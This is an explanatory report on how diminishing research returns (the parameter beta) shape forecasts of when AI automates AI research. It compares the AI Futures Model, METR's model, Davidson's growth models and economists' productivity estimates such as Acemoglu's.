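Ho and Whitfill's proposal to assign compute budgets to teams at random would help distinguish the two. Because the teams start from the same technology, they face equally difficult ideas. In the example with 100 times the labor, doubling experiment compute speeds up progress by 98 percent if σ is ½, but by only 8 percent if σ is 2. Laboratories could also check whether the smallest useful experiment grows with frontier models.

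To measure the limits on parallel work, Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as making a small language model more efficient to train, for a fixed period. This would show how many agents the laboratory can use before additional ones mostly duplicate others' work, and repeating the test with better coordination tools would show whether that number can grow. A useful variant would compare 1,000 agents working for one day with 100 agents working for ten. If λ is 1 and nothing limits parallel work, the two groups should make the same progress, however hard the problem becomes along the way. If the smaller group gets further, the cause is crowding or steps that have to happen in sequence.

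Researchers could identify hard-to-automate tasks from records of who does each step and how long finished AI work waits for a person. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish the share of technical advances that AI produces, how fast algorithmic efficiency grows inside their laboratories, and how they divide research spending among people, data, experiments and running AI systems that do research. The spending data would also allow a much better estimate of σ than one based on 27 observations.

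Lambert's complexity brake is the hardest to separate from β, because a system that gets harder to improve as it advances is close to what β describes. The clearest sign that ideas are getting harder to find would be a team that makes smaller percentage improvements each year with the same skills, compute and time. This would count only if the team were free to switch to new approaches, as engineers did when they replaced vacuum tubes with transistors.

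## How much do published forecasts depend on this assumption?

Without results from these experiments, some forecasters assume a value for β, some extrapolate a trend that already reflects it, and others rely on expert judgment. Where a forecast is detailed enough to check, changing β within a plausible range moves the predicted date for automating AI research by about five years, less than changing several other assumptions does. But β matters far more if staff and computing power stop growing.

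### From brain comparisons to research models

The earliest forecasts of this kind looked only at hardware. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec compared the speed of computers with that of the human brain and predicted human-level AI by 2010. In 1999 he moved the date to 2040.

Cotra's 2020 biological anchors report included algorithmic progress by converting it into an equivalent increase in training compute. Epoch AI's *direct approach interactive model* uses a similar method, starting from an estimate by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu (2022) that computer vision algorithms became about 2.5 times as efficient each year. It then multiplies this growth rate by a factor from an internal poll, because progress toward transformative AI might be faster or slower than progress in computer vision.

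A historical rate like this already includes past diminishing returns, but it does not change if laboratories stop hiring. It is also very uncertain. The 80 percent interval for computer vision runs from 1.8-fold to 6-fold a year, which compounds over ten years to a gain of between 280-fold and 56 million-fold.

Davidson's Full Takeoff Model (2023) replaced the fixed rate with a model of research. It divides software and hardware research into many tasks and estimates how much effective compute must increase for AI to go from doing 20 percent of them to doing all of them. The share of automated tasks and the supply of compute for experiments determine research effort. An equation like the idea production function, with diminishing returns included, then converts that effort into better software. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) uses the same kind of growth theory and adds the cost of expanding chip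 production quickly.

According to AI Futures Project, updating Davidson's Full Takeoff Model with newer data moves its date for AGI from 2040 to the late 2020s or early 2030s, because compute and algorithms have both improved faster than Davidson expected. This shift of roughly a decade involves no change in the theory of how research works. GATE's median settings give a date of 2034.

### The AI Futures Model

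The AI Futures Model, which AI Futures Project released in December 2025, is more detailed. Its first major milestone is an "automated coder," an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. Next comes a "superhuman AI researcher," which makes the company's human researchers obsolete too. In the notation of the idea production function, the central equation is:

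(1/A) dA/dt = A^(−β) T X

Here research effort is the product of T and X. T is "research taste," or skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. X measures how much experimental work the laboratory gets done, and depends on experiment compute C and coding labor L:

X = (a C^(0.65ρ) + (1 − a) L^(0.5ρ))^(1/ρ), with ρ ≈ −0.15

L includes the work of AI systems, and the constant a sets the weight of compute. The value of ρ corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of about 0.87, so extra coding is of limited use without more chips.

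Diminishing returns appear in two forms. The exponent β makes further improvements harder to find as software advances. The exponents 0.65 and 0.5 reduce the gains from doing more at once, so a laboratory has to quadruple its coding labor to double that labor's contribution. AI Futures Project took some parameter values from data and guessed the rest. It calls its estimate of how quickly research gets harder fairly aggressive, meaning that the estimate favors fast progress.

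As software improves and training compute grows, AI takes over more coding tasks and its research taste gets better. The December version extrapolates METR's time horizons to estimate how good AI must be to count as an automated coder. If each doubling of the time horizon takes less progress than the one before, the forecast date is much earlier than if every doubling is equally hard. Doublings could get easier because a system that can work for a year may need few new skills to work for two. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), this assumption alone can move the forecast date for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

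With the settings of Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the model's authors, the automated coder arrives five years later, in 2034, if each doubling of the time horizon is equally hard. If time horizons also double every four months, as they have recently, the date becomes 2030. Of the other assumptions, the present doubling time and the time horizon an automated coder needs affect this date most. The published sensitivity tests don't isolate the effect of β.

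The new model forecast a superhuman coder, a slightly more demanding milestone, five years later than the model behind *AI 2027*. About two years of the difference came from a smaller estimated effect of early automation, partly due to the correction for diminishing returns described earlier. Slower expected growth in staff and compute, the inclusion of experiment compute, and new parameter estimates each added about a year. Diminishing returns therefore explain at most about two of the five years.

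They matter more after AI takes over research. To isolate the effect of research taste, suppose that compute and coding labor stay fixed and that T rises in proportion to A^m. The growth rate of software is then proportional to A^(m−β), so progress speeds up if m is greater than β. This is the same as the earlier feedback condition, except that researchers become better rather than more numerous.

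With the settings of Eli Lifland, another author, progress speeds up in this way in 38 percent of simulations. In the median case, each doubling of AI's contribution to research takes 20 percent longer than the last, which implies that m is only about 0.8 times β. AI could still become superintelligent soon after an automated coder arrives, because the full model also includes growing compute. The model put the chance of this happening within three years at 43 percent. Lifland raised this to 60 percent, mainly because the model leaves out the automation of chip production and the wider economy.

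The *AI 2027* model gave a faster takeoff than AI Futures Project's later model, but β explains little of the difference. AI Futures Project attributes most of it to the later model's lower estimate of how quickly AI's research taste improves.

### Why did the dates move in 2026?

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. In August, the group added two ways to estimate how capable an automated coder must be. One extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue. The other, which the group prefers, extrapolates "coding uplift," the factor by which AI speeds up programmers.

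A simple version of the uplift method doesn't use β at all. Kokotajlo estimated that AI already made programmers twice as fast, that the gain above 1 doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The gain therefore has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings:

log₂(19) × 5 months ≈ 21 months

If the count starts in August 2026, the automated coder arrives around May 2028. But the starting uplift is hard to measure. Kokotajlo treats 1.04, the low end of a METR study, as roughly a lower bound, and starting from that figure would move the date to 2030. The trend may be faster than he assumes. Anthropic's staff surveys suggest that uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, but the two surveys covered different groups and relied on employees' own estimates.

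AI Futures Project found that the simple version gave results similar to the full model, which does include β. Its time-horizon and revenue methods also gave similar dates for the automated coder. This agreement is somewhat reassuring, but all three methods use the same model of research, and the same forecasters chose their settings.

The largest revision came in November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* to METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with AI responsible for most of the speedup. They calculated that AI's effect on progress was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

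| Forecast made | Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Lifland | Automated coder | Median mid-2032 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Median mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Brendan Halstead | Automated coder | 60 percent chance by January 2030 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | Superhuman AI researcher | 50 percent chance before 2029 |
| November 2026 | All authors | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 |

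The August and November forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. Lifland and colleagues published the November update quickly and warned that the modeling might contain errors, though they thought these were very unlikely to change the main conclusions. METR's range for the speedup is wide, and this estimate can move a forecast by a year or more. Lifland and colleagues revised their dates because of new evidence about how much AI already helps, not because of a change in how quickly ideas get harder to find.

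### What happens if only β changes?

METR's simpler model is easier to test because it has 8 parameters instead of 33. Its equation for software progress is:

(1/A) dA/dt = (L / (1 − f))^α C^ζ A^(−β)

In this equation, L is human labor, C is compute, and f is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the remaining tasks, so at f = 0.9 each of those tasks gets ten times as much human labor. As software and compute improve, f rises toward 1 but never reaches it. METR deliberately chose this and other cautious assumptions, and still got a median date of 2032 for AI to automate 99 percent of AI research.

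METR admits that its parameter ranges, including 0.3 to 1 for β, are basically educated guesses. It finds that β and the speed of automation affect the forecast date most, and that even a β of 0.9 gives 2034. The next table shows solutions to the equations with every parameter except β at the middle of METR's range, first with METR's assumptions about staff and compute, then with both held constant from 2029.

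| β | 99 percent automation if inputs keep growing | 99 percent automation if inputs stop growing in 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2030 | 2031 |
| 0.65 | 2033 | Early 22nd century |
| 1 | 2035 | After thousands of years |

In the first case, varying β across its whole range shifts the forecast by about five years. The effect is modest because METR requires every version of the model to start with software efficiency growing fivefold a year. A higher β therefore only makes progress slow down more from here, and growing inputs offset much of that slowdown.

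If inputs stop growing, only automation can offset the growing difficulty of finding improvements. At a β of 0.3, the laboratory is so close to the target by 2029 that the freeze delays it by about a year. At 0.65 or above, the remaining improvements are too hard for a fixed supply of people and chips to find in any reasonable time. A complete freeze is unlikely, but the comparison shows why a single figure for the importance of β would be misleading.

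The second influential parameter is how much better AI has to become to automate more research. METR assumes that going from 50 to 73 percent of tasks takes between 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute. With β at 0.65 and inputs growing, the date varies from about 2029 to 2038 across this range, nearly twice as much as it varies across the range of β.

None of these dates requires self-sustaining acceleration. When f is close to 1, automation raises research effort in proportion to A^(αv), where v is the speed of automation. The highest value of αv in METR's ranges is about 0.23, which is below even the lowest β, so diminishing returns eventually outweigh AI's help throughout these ranges. Even so, AI's help and growing inputs are enough to automate nearly all AI research in the 2030s in the model. The model may underestimate acceleration because it leaves out improvements in research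 taste, or overestimate it if some tasks are hard to automate for reasons that effective compute doesn't capture. METR doubts that anyone can test the model against earlier data, because AI did little AI research before 2025.

### Forecasts without a research model

Surveys of experts can give much later dates. In the 2023 survey of AI academics, even the earlier of the two medians was 2047. But AI Futures Project points out that the answers varied greatly depending on whether respondents were asked for the chance of reaching a milestone by a given year or the year when that chance would reach a given level. The group also doubts that most experts have thought much about when AGI will arrive.

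Other forecasts made without a research model give earlier dates. In late 2025, a combined estimate from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold put the chance of AGI by 2030 at 50 percent. Anthropic and OpenAI, which AI Futures Project counts among the most optimistic forecasters, mentioned dates such as 2027 and 2028.

Different definitions probably explain only part of the gap between the academics' median of 2047 and AI Futures Project's dates. AI Futures Project also forecasts when AI will match leading specialists in nearly every kind of mental work, and expects this within a few years of an automated coder. The survey is also three years old, so it predates most of the evidence about how much AI now helps researchers. The rest of the disagreement is probably about how far AI still has to go and how fast it will get there. The academics may have considered diminishing returns,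 but their forecast doesn't come from an equation, so nobody can change that one assumption and see how the median moves.

Erdil and Besiroglu, who made the 2022 estimate for computer vision, gave similarly late dates in an April 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Erdil expected AI that can do everything a remote worker does around 2045, and Besiroglu expected it somewhat sooner. They thought AI still lacked several important abilities that would take large increases in compute to develop. They also doubted that AI researchers could speed up progress much without more compute for experiments. These arguments are mainly about the abilities AI still lacks and the scarcity of inputs, and they could hold even if β were low.

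Both men also co-wrote GATE, whose median settings give AGI in 2034. The definitions may not match exactly, but the two men's forecasts differ from the model's by about a decade, which suggests that much of the disagreement comes from factors outside the equations.

Extrapolating revenue, by contrast, gives an early date without any model of research. Revenue at the leading AI companies was about $20 billion in late 2025 and growing 4.1-fold a year, according to AI Futures Project. At that rate it would reach $100 trillion, most of the world economy, around the end of 2031. If revenue only doubled each year, it would take until 2038. Diminishing returns affect this forecast only through revenue growth, which also depends on prices, competition and everything else that affects sales.

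### Where does the spread come from?

The available comparisons give an idea of the relative sizes of the effects, but they don't add up to a complete breakdown because they use different models and milestones, and some of the effects overlap.

| What changes | Comparison | Difference in date |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | 2023 survey: all tasks or all occupations | 69 years |
| Remaining gap | AI Futures Model: how time horizons grow | 21 years |
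| Remaining gap | METR's model: how quickly capability leads to automation | 9 years |
| Difficulty of ideas | METR's model: β from 0.3 to 1 | 5 years |
| Difficulty of ideas and early AI help | Correction to the *AI 2027* model | 2 years |
| Input growth | Correction to the *AI 2027* model | 1 year |

The 69-year difference comes partly from how the survey worded its questions, since AI that can do every task should in principle be able to do every job. Even so, definitions and the remaining gap explain more of the spread in published forecasts than diminishing returns do. Forecasters who expect an automated coder within a few years could disagree considerably about β and still give similar dates.

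Input growth looks unimportant in the table only because the correction was small. In METR's model, stopping that growth altogether in 2029 matters more than anything else unless β is low. β therefore probably has its largest effect on the late end of the forecasts, where spending and hiring slow down before AI arrives. In December 2025, Lifland's median for the automated coder was 2032, but he gave a 10 percent chance that it would come after 2085.

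## If transformative AI arrives, does the difficulty of ideas make its effects larger or smaller?

Forecasters who agree on when AI will take over research can still disagree about how much the world would change afterward. When ideas are harder to find, people make slower progress on their own, so future growth depends more on AI, but each AI researcher also adds less.

### Would progress stagnate without AI?

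Karnofsky, in *Why it matters if "ideas get harder to find"*, thinks research productivity is falling because ideas naturally get harder to find. Many people instead ask what has gone wrong with scientific culture, which he thinks misreads the evidence. Drawing on a growth model by Charles Jones, he expects innovation to stagnate by default unless the number of people looking for ideas grows fast enough.

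That number can grow for a while without population growth if more people get the nutrition, education and contacts they need to become scientists. But the share of people with a decent chance of becoming innovators can't rise forever. Karnofsky argues that keeping up the pace in the long run takes a growing population or something with a similar effect, such as advanced AI. He thinks AI could cause an explosion in innovation, and that without it the world is probably heading for stagnation. He expects better institutions to help, but not as much.

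The idea production function gives a sense of how slow progress could become. If productivity in the whole economy is growing by 1 percent a year when research effort stops growing, and β is 3, a round figure close to Bloom and colleagues' 3.4, growth falls to 0.4 percent a year after 50 years. After a century, productivity is 59 percent higher than at the start, whereas steady growth of 1 percent would have made it 2.7 times as high.

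If research effort keeps expanding at its historical pace, it can sustain productivity growth of about 1.3 percent a year, so stagnation isn't inevitable. Karnofsky's argument therefore depends on human research effort eventually growing more slowly, which seems likely if populations stop growing.

### What would a thousandfold increase in research do?

Now suppose that AI raises research effort 1,000-fold for ten years, starting from the same economy. Effort here includes people, AI systems and the equipment they use, so the example assumes that laboratories and instruments keep up with the number of researchers. If productivity A starts at 1, solving the idea production function for constant effort gives:

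A^β = 1 + β × 0.01 × E^λ × t

where E is effort compared with today and t is the number of years. If λ is 1, A^3 is 1 + 3 × 0.01 × 1,000 × 10, or 301, so productivity rises 6.7-fold. If λ is 0.5, because researchers often duplicate each other's work, it rises 2.2-fold.

| Research effort for ten years | Productivity at the end | Equivalent growth at a steady 1 percent | Equivalent research at today's level of effort |
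|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1.09 times | 9 years | 10 years |
| 1,000-fold, λ = 1 | 6.7 times | 190 years | 10,000 years |
| 1,000-fold, λ = 0.5 | 2.2 times | 78 years | 316 years |

With Bloom and colleagues' exact β of 3.4, the gains are 5.6-fold and 2.1-fold.

The two right-hand columns differ so much because today's researchers couldn't sustain 1 percent growth without more help. AI would save 10,000 years compared with a research workforce of constant size, but only 190 years compared with steady growth.

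Changing β separates the two effects of harder ideas. The next table keeps λ at 1.

| β | Productivity after ten years of 1,000-fold effort | Time today's research effort would need for a 6.7-fold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | More than 10^43 times | 190 years |
| 1 | 101 times | 570 years |
| 3 | 6.7 times | 10,000 years |

When ideas are harder to find (a higher β), a given number of AI researchers can produce much less growth. Any given amount of growth is also much harder to achieve without AI, so AI becomes more necessary. Karnofsky's argument is about this second effect.

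Most of the gain comes early. If λ is 1, productivity doubles in less than three months, but by the tenth year it is growing by only 3.3 percent a year. The early speed is unrealistic because no real economy could put new ideas to use in three months. The slowdown is more believable, and it happens because the AI workforce in this example stops growing.

### How fast could the AI workforce grow?

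Genewein and colleagues, who mostly work at Google DeepMind, agree that research probably gets harder in AI, as it does in other fields. They argue that automation could outweigh this because automated researchers are much easier to add than human ones. The number of chip researchers took four decades to grow 18-fold, but an AI laboratory could run about 20 times as many automated researchers within hours by taking computing power from other work, or within weeks by installing new chips.

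A laboratory could also run 18 times as many AI researchers by waiting about 15 months, if effective compute grows tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate. This would cost somewhat more, because part of that growth comes from spending more on chips. They conclude that the rising difficulty of research is "perhaps only a minor friction," unless AI progress stops before AI systems become useful researchers.

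Their comparison uses chips, a favorable example because r is about 5 if λ is 1, so extra research produces large gains. In the wider economy, with β at 3, the effect would be large but not explosive. Raising research effort 18-fold for ten years would make productivity 1.9 times as high, compared with 1.09 times if effort stayed the same.

Sustained growth in the AI workforce would matter more than a single jump. If research effort grew tenfold every year and r were a third, productivity would eventually more than double each year. But effective compute can't keep growing tenfold a year if investment levels off and algorithms improve more slowly, which might happen for the reasons given in the case for a delay.

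The argument also covers only the thinking part of research, not experiments or data collection. Alexander Lerchner, who co-wrote the paper, suggests that systems trained mainly on human concepts may be unable to form fundamentally new ones. For example, a model trained only on pre-Newtonian science would be very unlikely to arrive at general relativity. If Lerchner is right, AI would need to develop concepts from raw observations and test them against the physical world, where chemical reactions take time and living organisms are too complex to simulate precisely. Genewein and colleagues treat this as an open question.

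Slow experiments would reduce the gains from AI, but by less than they reduce research effort. If they held the increase in effective research effort to 10-fold instead of 1,000-fold, with β at 3 and λ at 1, productivity would still rise 1.6-fold in ten years, equivalent to 46 years of growth at 1 percent. Productivity would end up only about four times lower than in the original example, with a hundred times less effort, because effort beyond the first 10-fold increase adds relatively little when ideas are very hard to find.

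### How can growth explode if every field has diminishing returns?

These examples take the size of the AI workforce as given. In practice, it depends on software, chips and money, and AI could help increase all three. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a plain-language account of their 2026 paper, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues explain how these connections could produce explosive growth even if no single field could sustain it alone.

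As a simplified example, suppose that AI does all the research on software and chips, that r is 0.6 in both fields, and that a laboratory starts with 10 percent more AI labor. The extra research eventually makes software 6 percent more efficient and chips 6 percent better. Together, these improvements let the laboratory run about 12 percent more AI labor, which is more than the original 10 percent, so each round of gains is larger than the last. If only software improved, the laboratory could run just 6 percent more AI labor, which would lead to a further gain of 3.6 percent, and the effect would die out.

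Progress accelerates in this example if the two values of r add up to more than 1. If AI does only a share f of the research tasks in each field, and 1 percent more AI labor raises research effort by f percent, the condition becomes:

f × (r for software + r for chips) > 1

With r at 1 for software and 5 for chips, AI would have to do only about 17 percent of the tasks. The full model adds the rest of the economy, where AI produces goods and services and part of the income pays for more computing power. Davidson and colleagues calculate that growth becomes explosive if AI automates 13 percent of tasks in every sector, and that automating 8 percent would be enough to double the economy's long-run growth rate.

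The threshold is low largely because computing hardware has improved so much in response to research. Automating a task in hardware research moves the economy about ten times as far toward explosive growth as automating a task in goods production. The result therefore depends heavily on how economists measure progress in chips. For instance, halving r for chips to 2.5 raises the threshold in the simplified example from 17 to 29 percent.

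The 13 percent figure also assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between automated and human tasks, which rules out weak links. If they exist, the acceleration fades unless AI takes over new tasks quickly enough. Davidson and colleagues consider such bottlenecks important, so 13 percent is better read as the threshold under favorable conditions than as a forecast.

If the feedback is only just strong enough to pass the threshold, it could still take many decades before output grew without limit. In a more extreme calculation, which also leaves out bottlenecks, full automation of software research and a small amount of automation elsewhere lead to a singularity within six years. Anton Korinek, one of the four authors, did this research at the University of Virginia but now works at the Anthropic Institute, part of a company with an interest in the question.

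### Could AI research speed up without the economy?

Davidson and colleagues' feedback loop requires AI to become useful in many parts of the economy. Cunningham and colleagues consider the possibility that AI improves mostly at AI research. They distinguish narrow capabilities, which help AI improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise economic output. Self-sustaining acceleration in algorithmic efficiency requires only narrow capabilities, so it could happen while broad capabilities advanced slowly.

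Whether the acceleration spreads depends on how much each further gain in algorithmic efficiency adds to broad capabilities. In a hypothetical example, each doubling of efficiency takes a quarter less time than the one before but adds 30 percent less to the useful work AI can do.

| Doubling of efficiency | Time needed | Gain in useful work | Gain per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 10% | 0.83% |
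| Second | 9 months | 7% | 0.78% |
| Third | 6.8 months | 4.9% | 0.73% |

Algorithmic progress speeds up by a third with every doubling, but AI's usefulness improves more and more slowly. A forecaster who looked only at algorithmic progress would wrongly expect an economic boom.

The acceleration could be narrow because results are much harder to check in business or medicine than in programming. Progress in business and medicine may also need data that better algorithms can't supply. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gains from a narrow acceleration to be concentrated in software, games, mathematics and similar fields. They think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one.

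They concede that the sharp division between narrow and broad capabilities is a simplification. An AI very good at optimizing algorithms might discover a way for models to learn from much less data, or to keep learning while people use them. This could quickly make AI more useful in the wider economy.

A narrow acceleration could also change the world without doing much for economic growth. Genewein and colleagues cite a case in which AI found and confirmed nearly a thousand security flaws in Linux, a widely used operating system, and drafted fixes for them. A company or government with much better AI than its rivals could gain a lot of power from such abilities. Cunningham and colleagues warn that an acceleration could turn a small technical lead into a large one.

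So far, AI's economic effects are small compared with its measured abilities. Yotzov and colleagues surveyed more than 5,000 executives, and nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their company's productivity or employment over the previous three years (cited in Cunningham and colleagues). On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years. Larger effects may still come, but these results are a reason not to infer them from progress in AI research alone.

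### Why does Acemoglu expect so little?

The best-known low estimate comes from Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, he estimates that AI will raise TFP by no more than 0.66 percent over ten years. He multiplies the share of tasks that AI affects by the average cost saving on those tasks. According to Inc. Russia, the share is about 5 percent of all work in the US economy because Acemoglu expects AI to be capable of automating simple office and cognitive tasks, about 20 percent of work, by the end of the 2020s, but thinks companies will automate only a quarter of that within ten years.

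According to Business Today's *‘AI won’t take your job anytime soon’*, he still held to the 5 percent figure in October 2026, though he called it "no more than a guesstimate." He expected AI to add about 1.5 percent to GDP over a decade.

This calculation covers only savings on existing tasks, so the difficulty of ideas doesn't affect it. Critics cited in The Irish Times' *Doubts creep in that generative AI can reverse stagnation of western productivity* (2024) objected that Acemoglu underrates AI's potential to advance science. Omitting scientific advances could matter even when ideas are hard to find. In the earlier example with a β of 3, doubling research effort for ten years makes productivity 7 percent higher than it would otherwise be if λ is 1, and 3 percent higher if λ is 0.5. Both figures are several times Acemoglu's upper limit. To produce these gains, however, AI would have to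 double research effort across the whole economy, and companies would have to use the results within the decade.

His estimate is also for current AI rather than transformative AI, so someone could accept it and still expect enormous effects from AGI. According to Yeniçağ's *Nobel ödüllü profesör uyardı*, he thinks large productivity gains would require systems close to AGI, and that today's language models are far from replacing human reasoning.

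Acemoglu thinks AI could automate 20 percent of work, which is above the 13 percent threshold for explosive growth in Davidson and colleagues' model. But he expects companies to automate only 5 percent, which is below even the model's 8 percent threshold for doubling growth. The figures aren't strictly comparable, since the model assumes equal automation in every sector and the tasks Acemoglu counts are mostly office work. Still, the disagreement between the two sides seems to be at least as much about the speed of adoption as about the abilities of AI.

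*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) applies Acemoglu's method to larger productivity gains, based on experiments with consultants, data analysts and managers. It multiplies 19.9 percent of tasks by a productivity boost of 175.1 percent and by labor's 57 percent share of costs, which gives a total gain of about 20 percent. Two of its choices account for much of the difference from Acemoglu's estimate. It leaves out his assumption that companies adopt only a quarter of the possible automation, and including that assumption would cut the result to 5 percent. It also treats the productivity boost as a cost saving, although a worker who becomes 2.75 times as productive reduces the labor cost of a task by only 64 percent. With the adoption assumption and the 64 percent saving, the total gain is just under 2 percent.

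권 (2026), in *AI로 향후 10년간 노동생산성 연 1.8%P 상승"…화이트칼라 타격*, reports two estimates that fall in between, both from a meeting of American economists. An OECD economist expected AI to add 0.3 to 0.9 percentage points a year to US TFP growth. Peter McCrory, an economist at Anthropic, thought current models alone could add 1.8 points a year to labor productivity growth, although bottlenecks might make the actual gain smaller.

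| Estimate | What it measures | Total gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | TFP | At most 0.66% |
| OECD economist | US TFP | 3–9% |
| Goldman Sachs, 2023 | World GDP | 7% |
| McCrory | Labor productivity | 20% |
| *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* | GDP | 20% |
| 1,000-fold research effort, β = 3, λ = 0.5 | Productivity | 119% |
| 1,000-fold research effort, β = 3, λ = 1 | Productivity | 570% |

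The first five rows mostly concern how AI will affect existing work, whereas the last two assume a research workforce that doesn't exist yet. So the gap between them mainly reflects disagreement about what AI will be able to do, and only partly disagreement about how hard ideas are to find.

### How long would the gains take to arrive?

New technologies usually spread slowly. Acemoglu compares AI to electricity. The first central power stations opened in New York and London in the early 1880s, but only half of factories and homes used electricity in the 1920s. He thinks AI could spread even more slowly, because companies have to divide work between people and models, retrain staff and decide what they want from the technology.

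Productivity can fall during this period before it rises, a pattern economists call the J-curve. Kristina McElheran of the University of Toronto found that American manufacturers that used AI heavily were about 1.3 percent less productive in the short term, while companies that got through the transition later improved. Erik Brynjolfsson, a Stanford economist who co-founded a company that helps businesses adopt AI, believes the US economy is already entering the rising part of the curve. He estimates that productivity grew by about 2.7 percent in 2025, nearly twice the average of the past decade. But much of the economic growth behind this figure could come from building AI infrastructure instead of using AI, according to The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity*.

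Politics could also delay the gains. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data center projects in the first three months of 2026.

Adoption could continue even if research on better AI stalled, because existing systems would keep getting cheaper to run. If costs fall fourfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues assume, work that takes $1 billion of computing power today would cost less than $1,000 in ten years. If harder ideas slowed the annual fall to 2.25-fold, the same work would cost about $300,000. Even at that price, many companies could afford work that only the richest can pay for now.

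Slow adoption would make productivity grow much more slowly in the 1,000-fold example. Suppose AI makes all the discoveries in ten years, but the economy takes 40 years to put them to use, roughly as long as electricity took to reach half of factories and homes. Spread evenly over those 40 years, the 6.7-fold gain would mean productivity growth of 4.9 percent a year, and the 2.2-fold gain, where λ is 0.5, would mean 2 percent. Both rates are much faster than the 1 percent at which the example started, but neither would by itself produce the 30 percent annual growth in output that Davidson called explosive.
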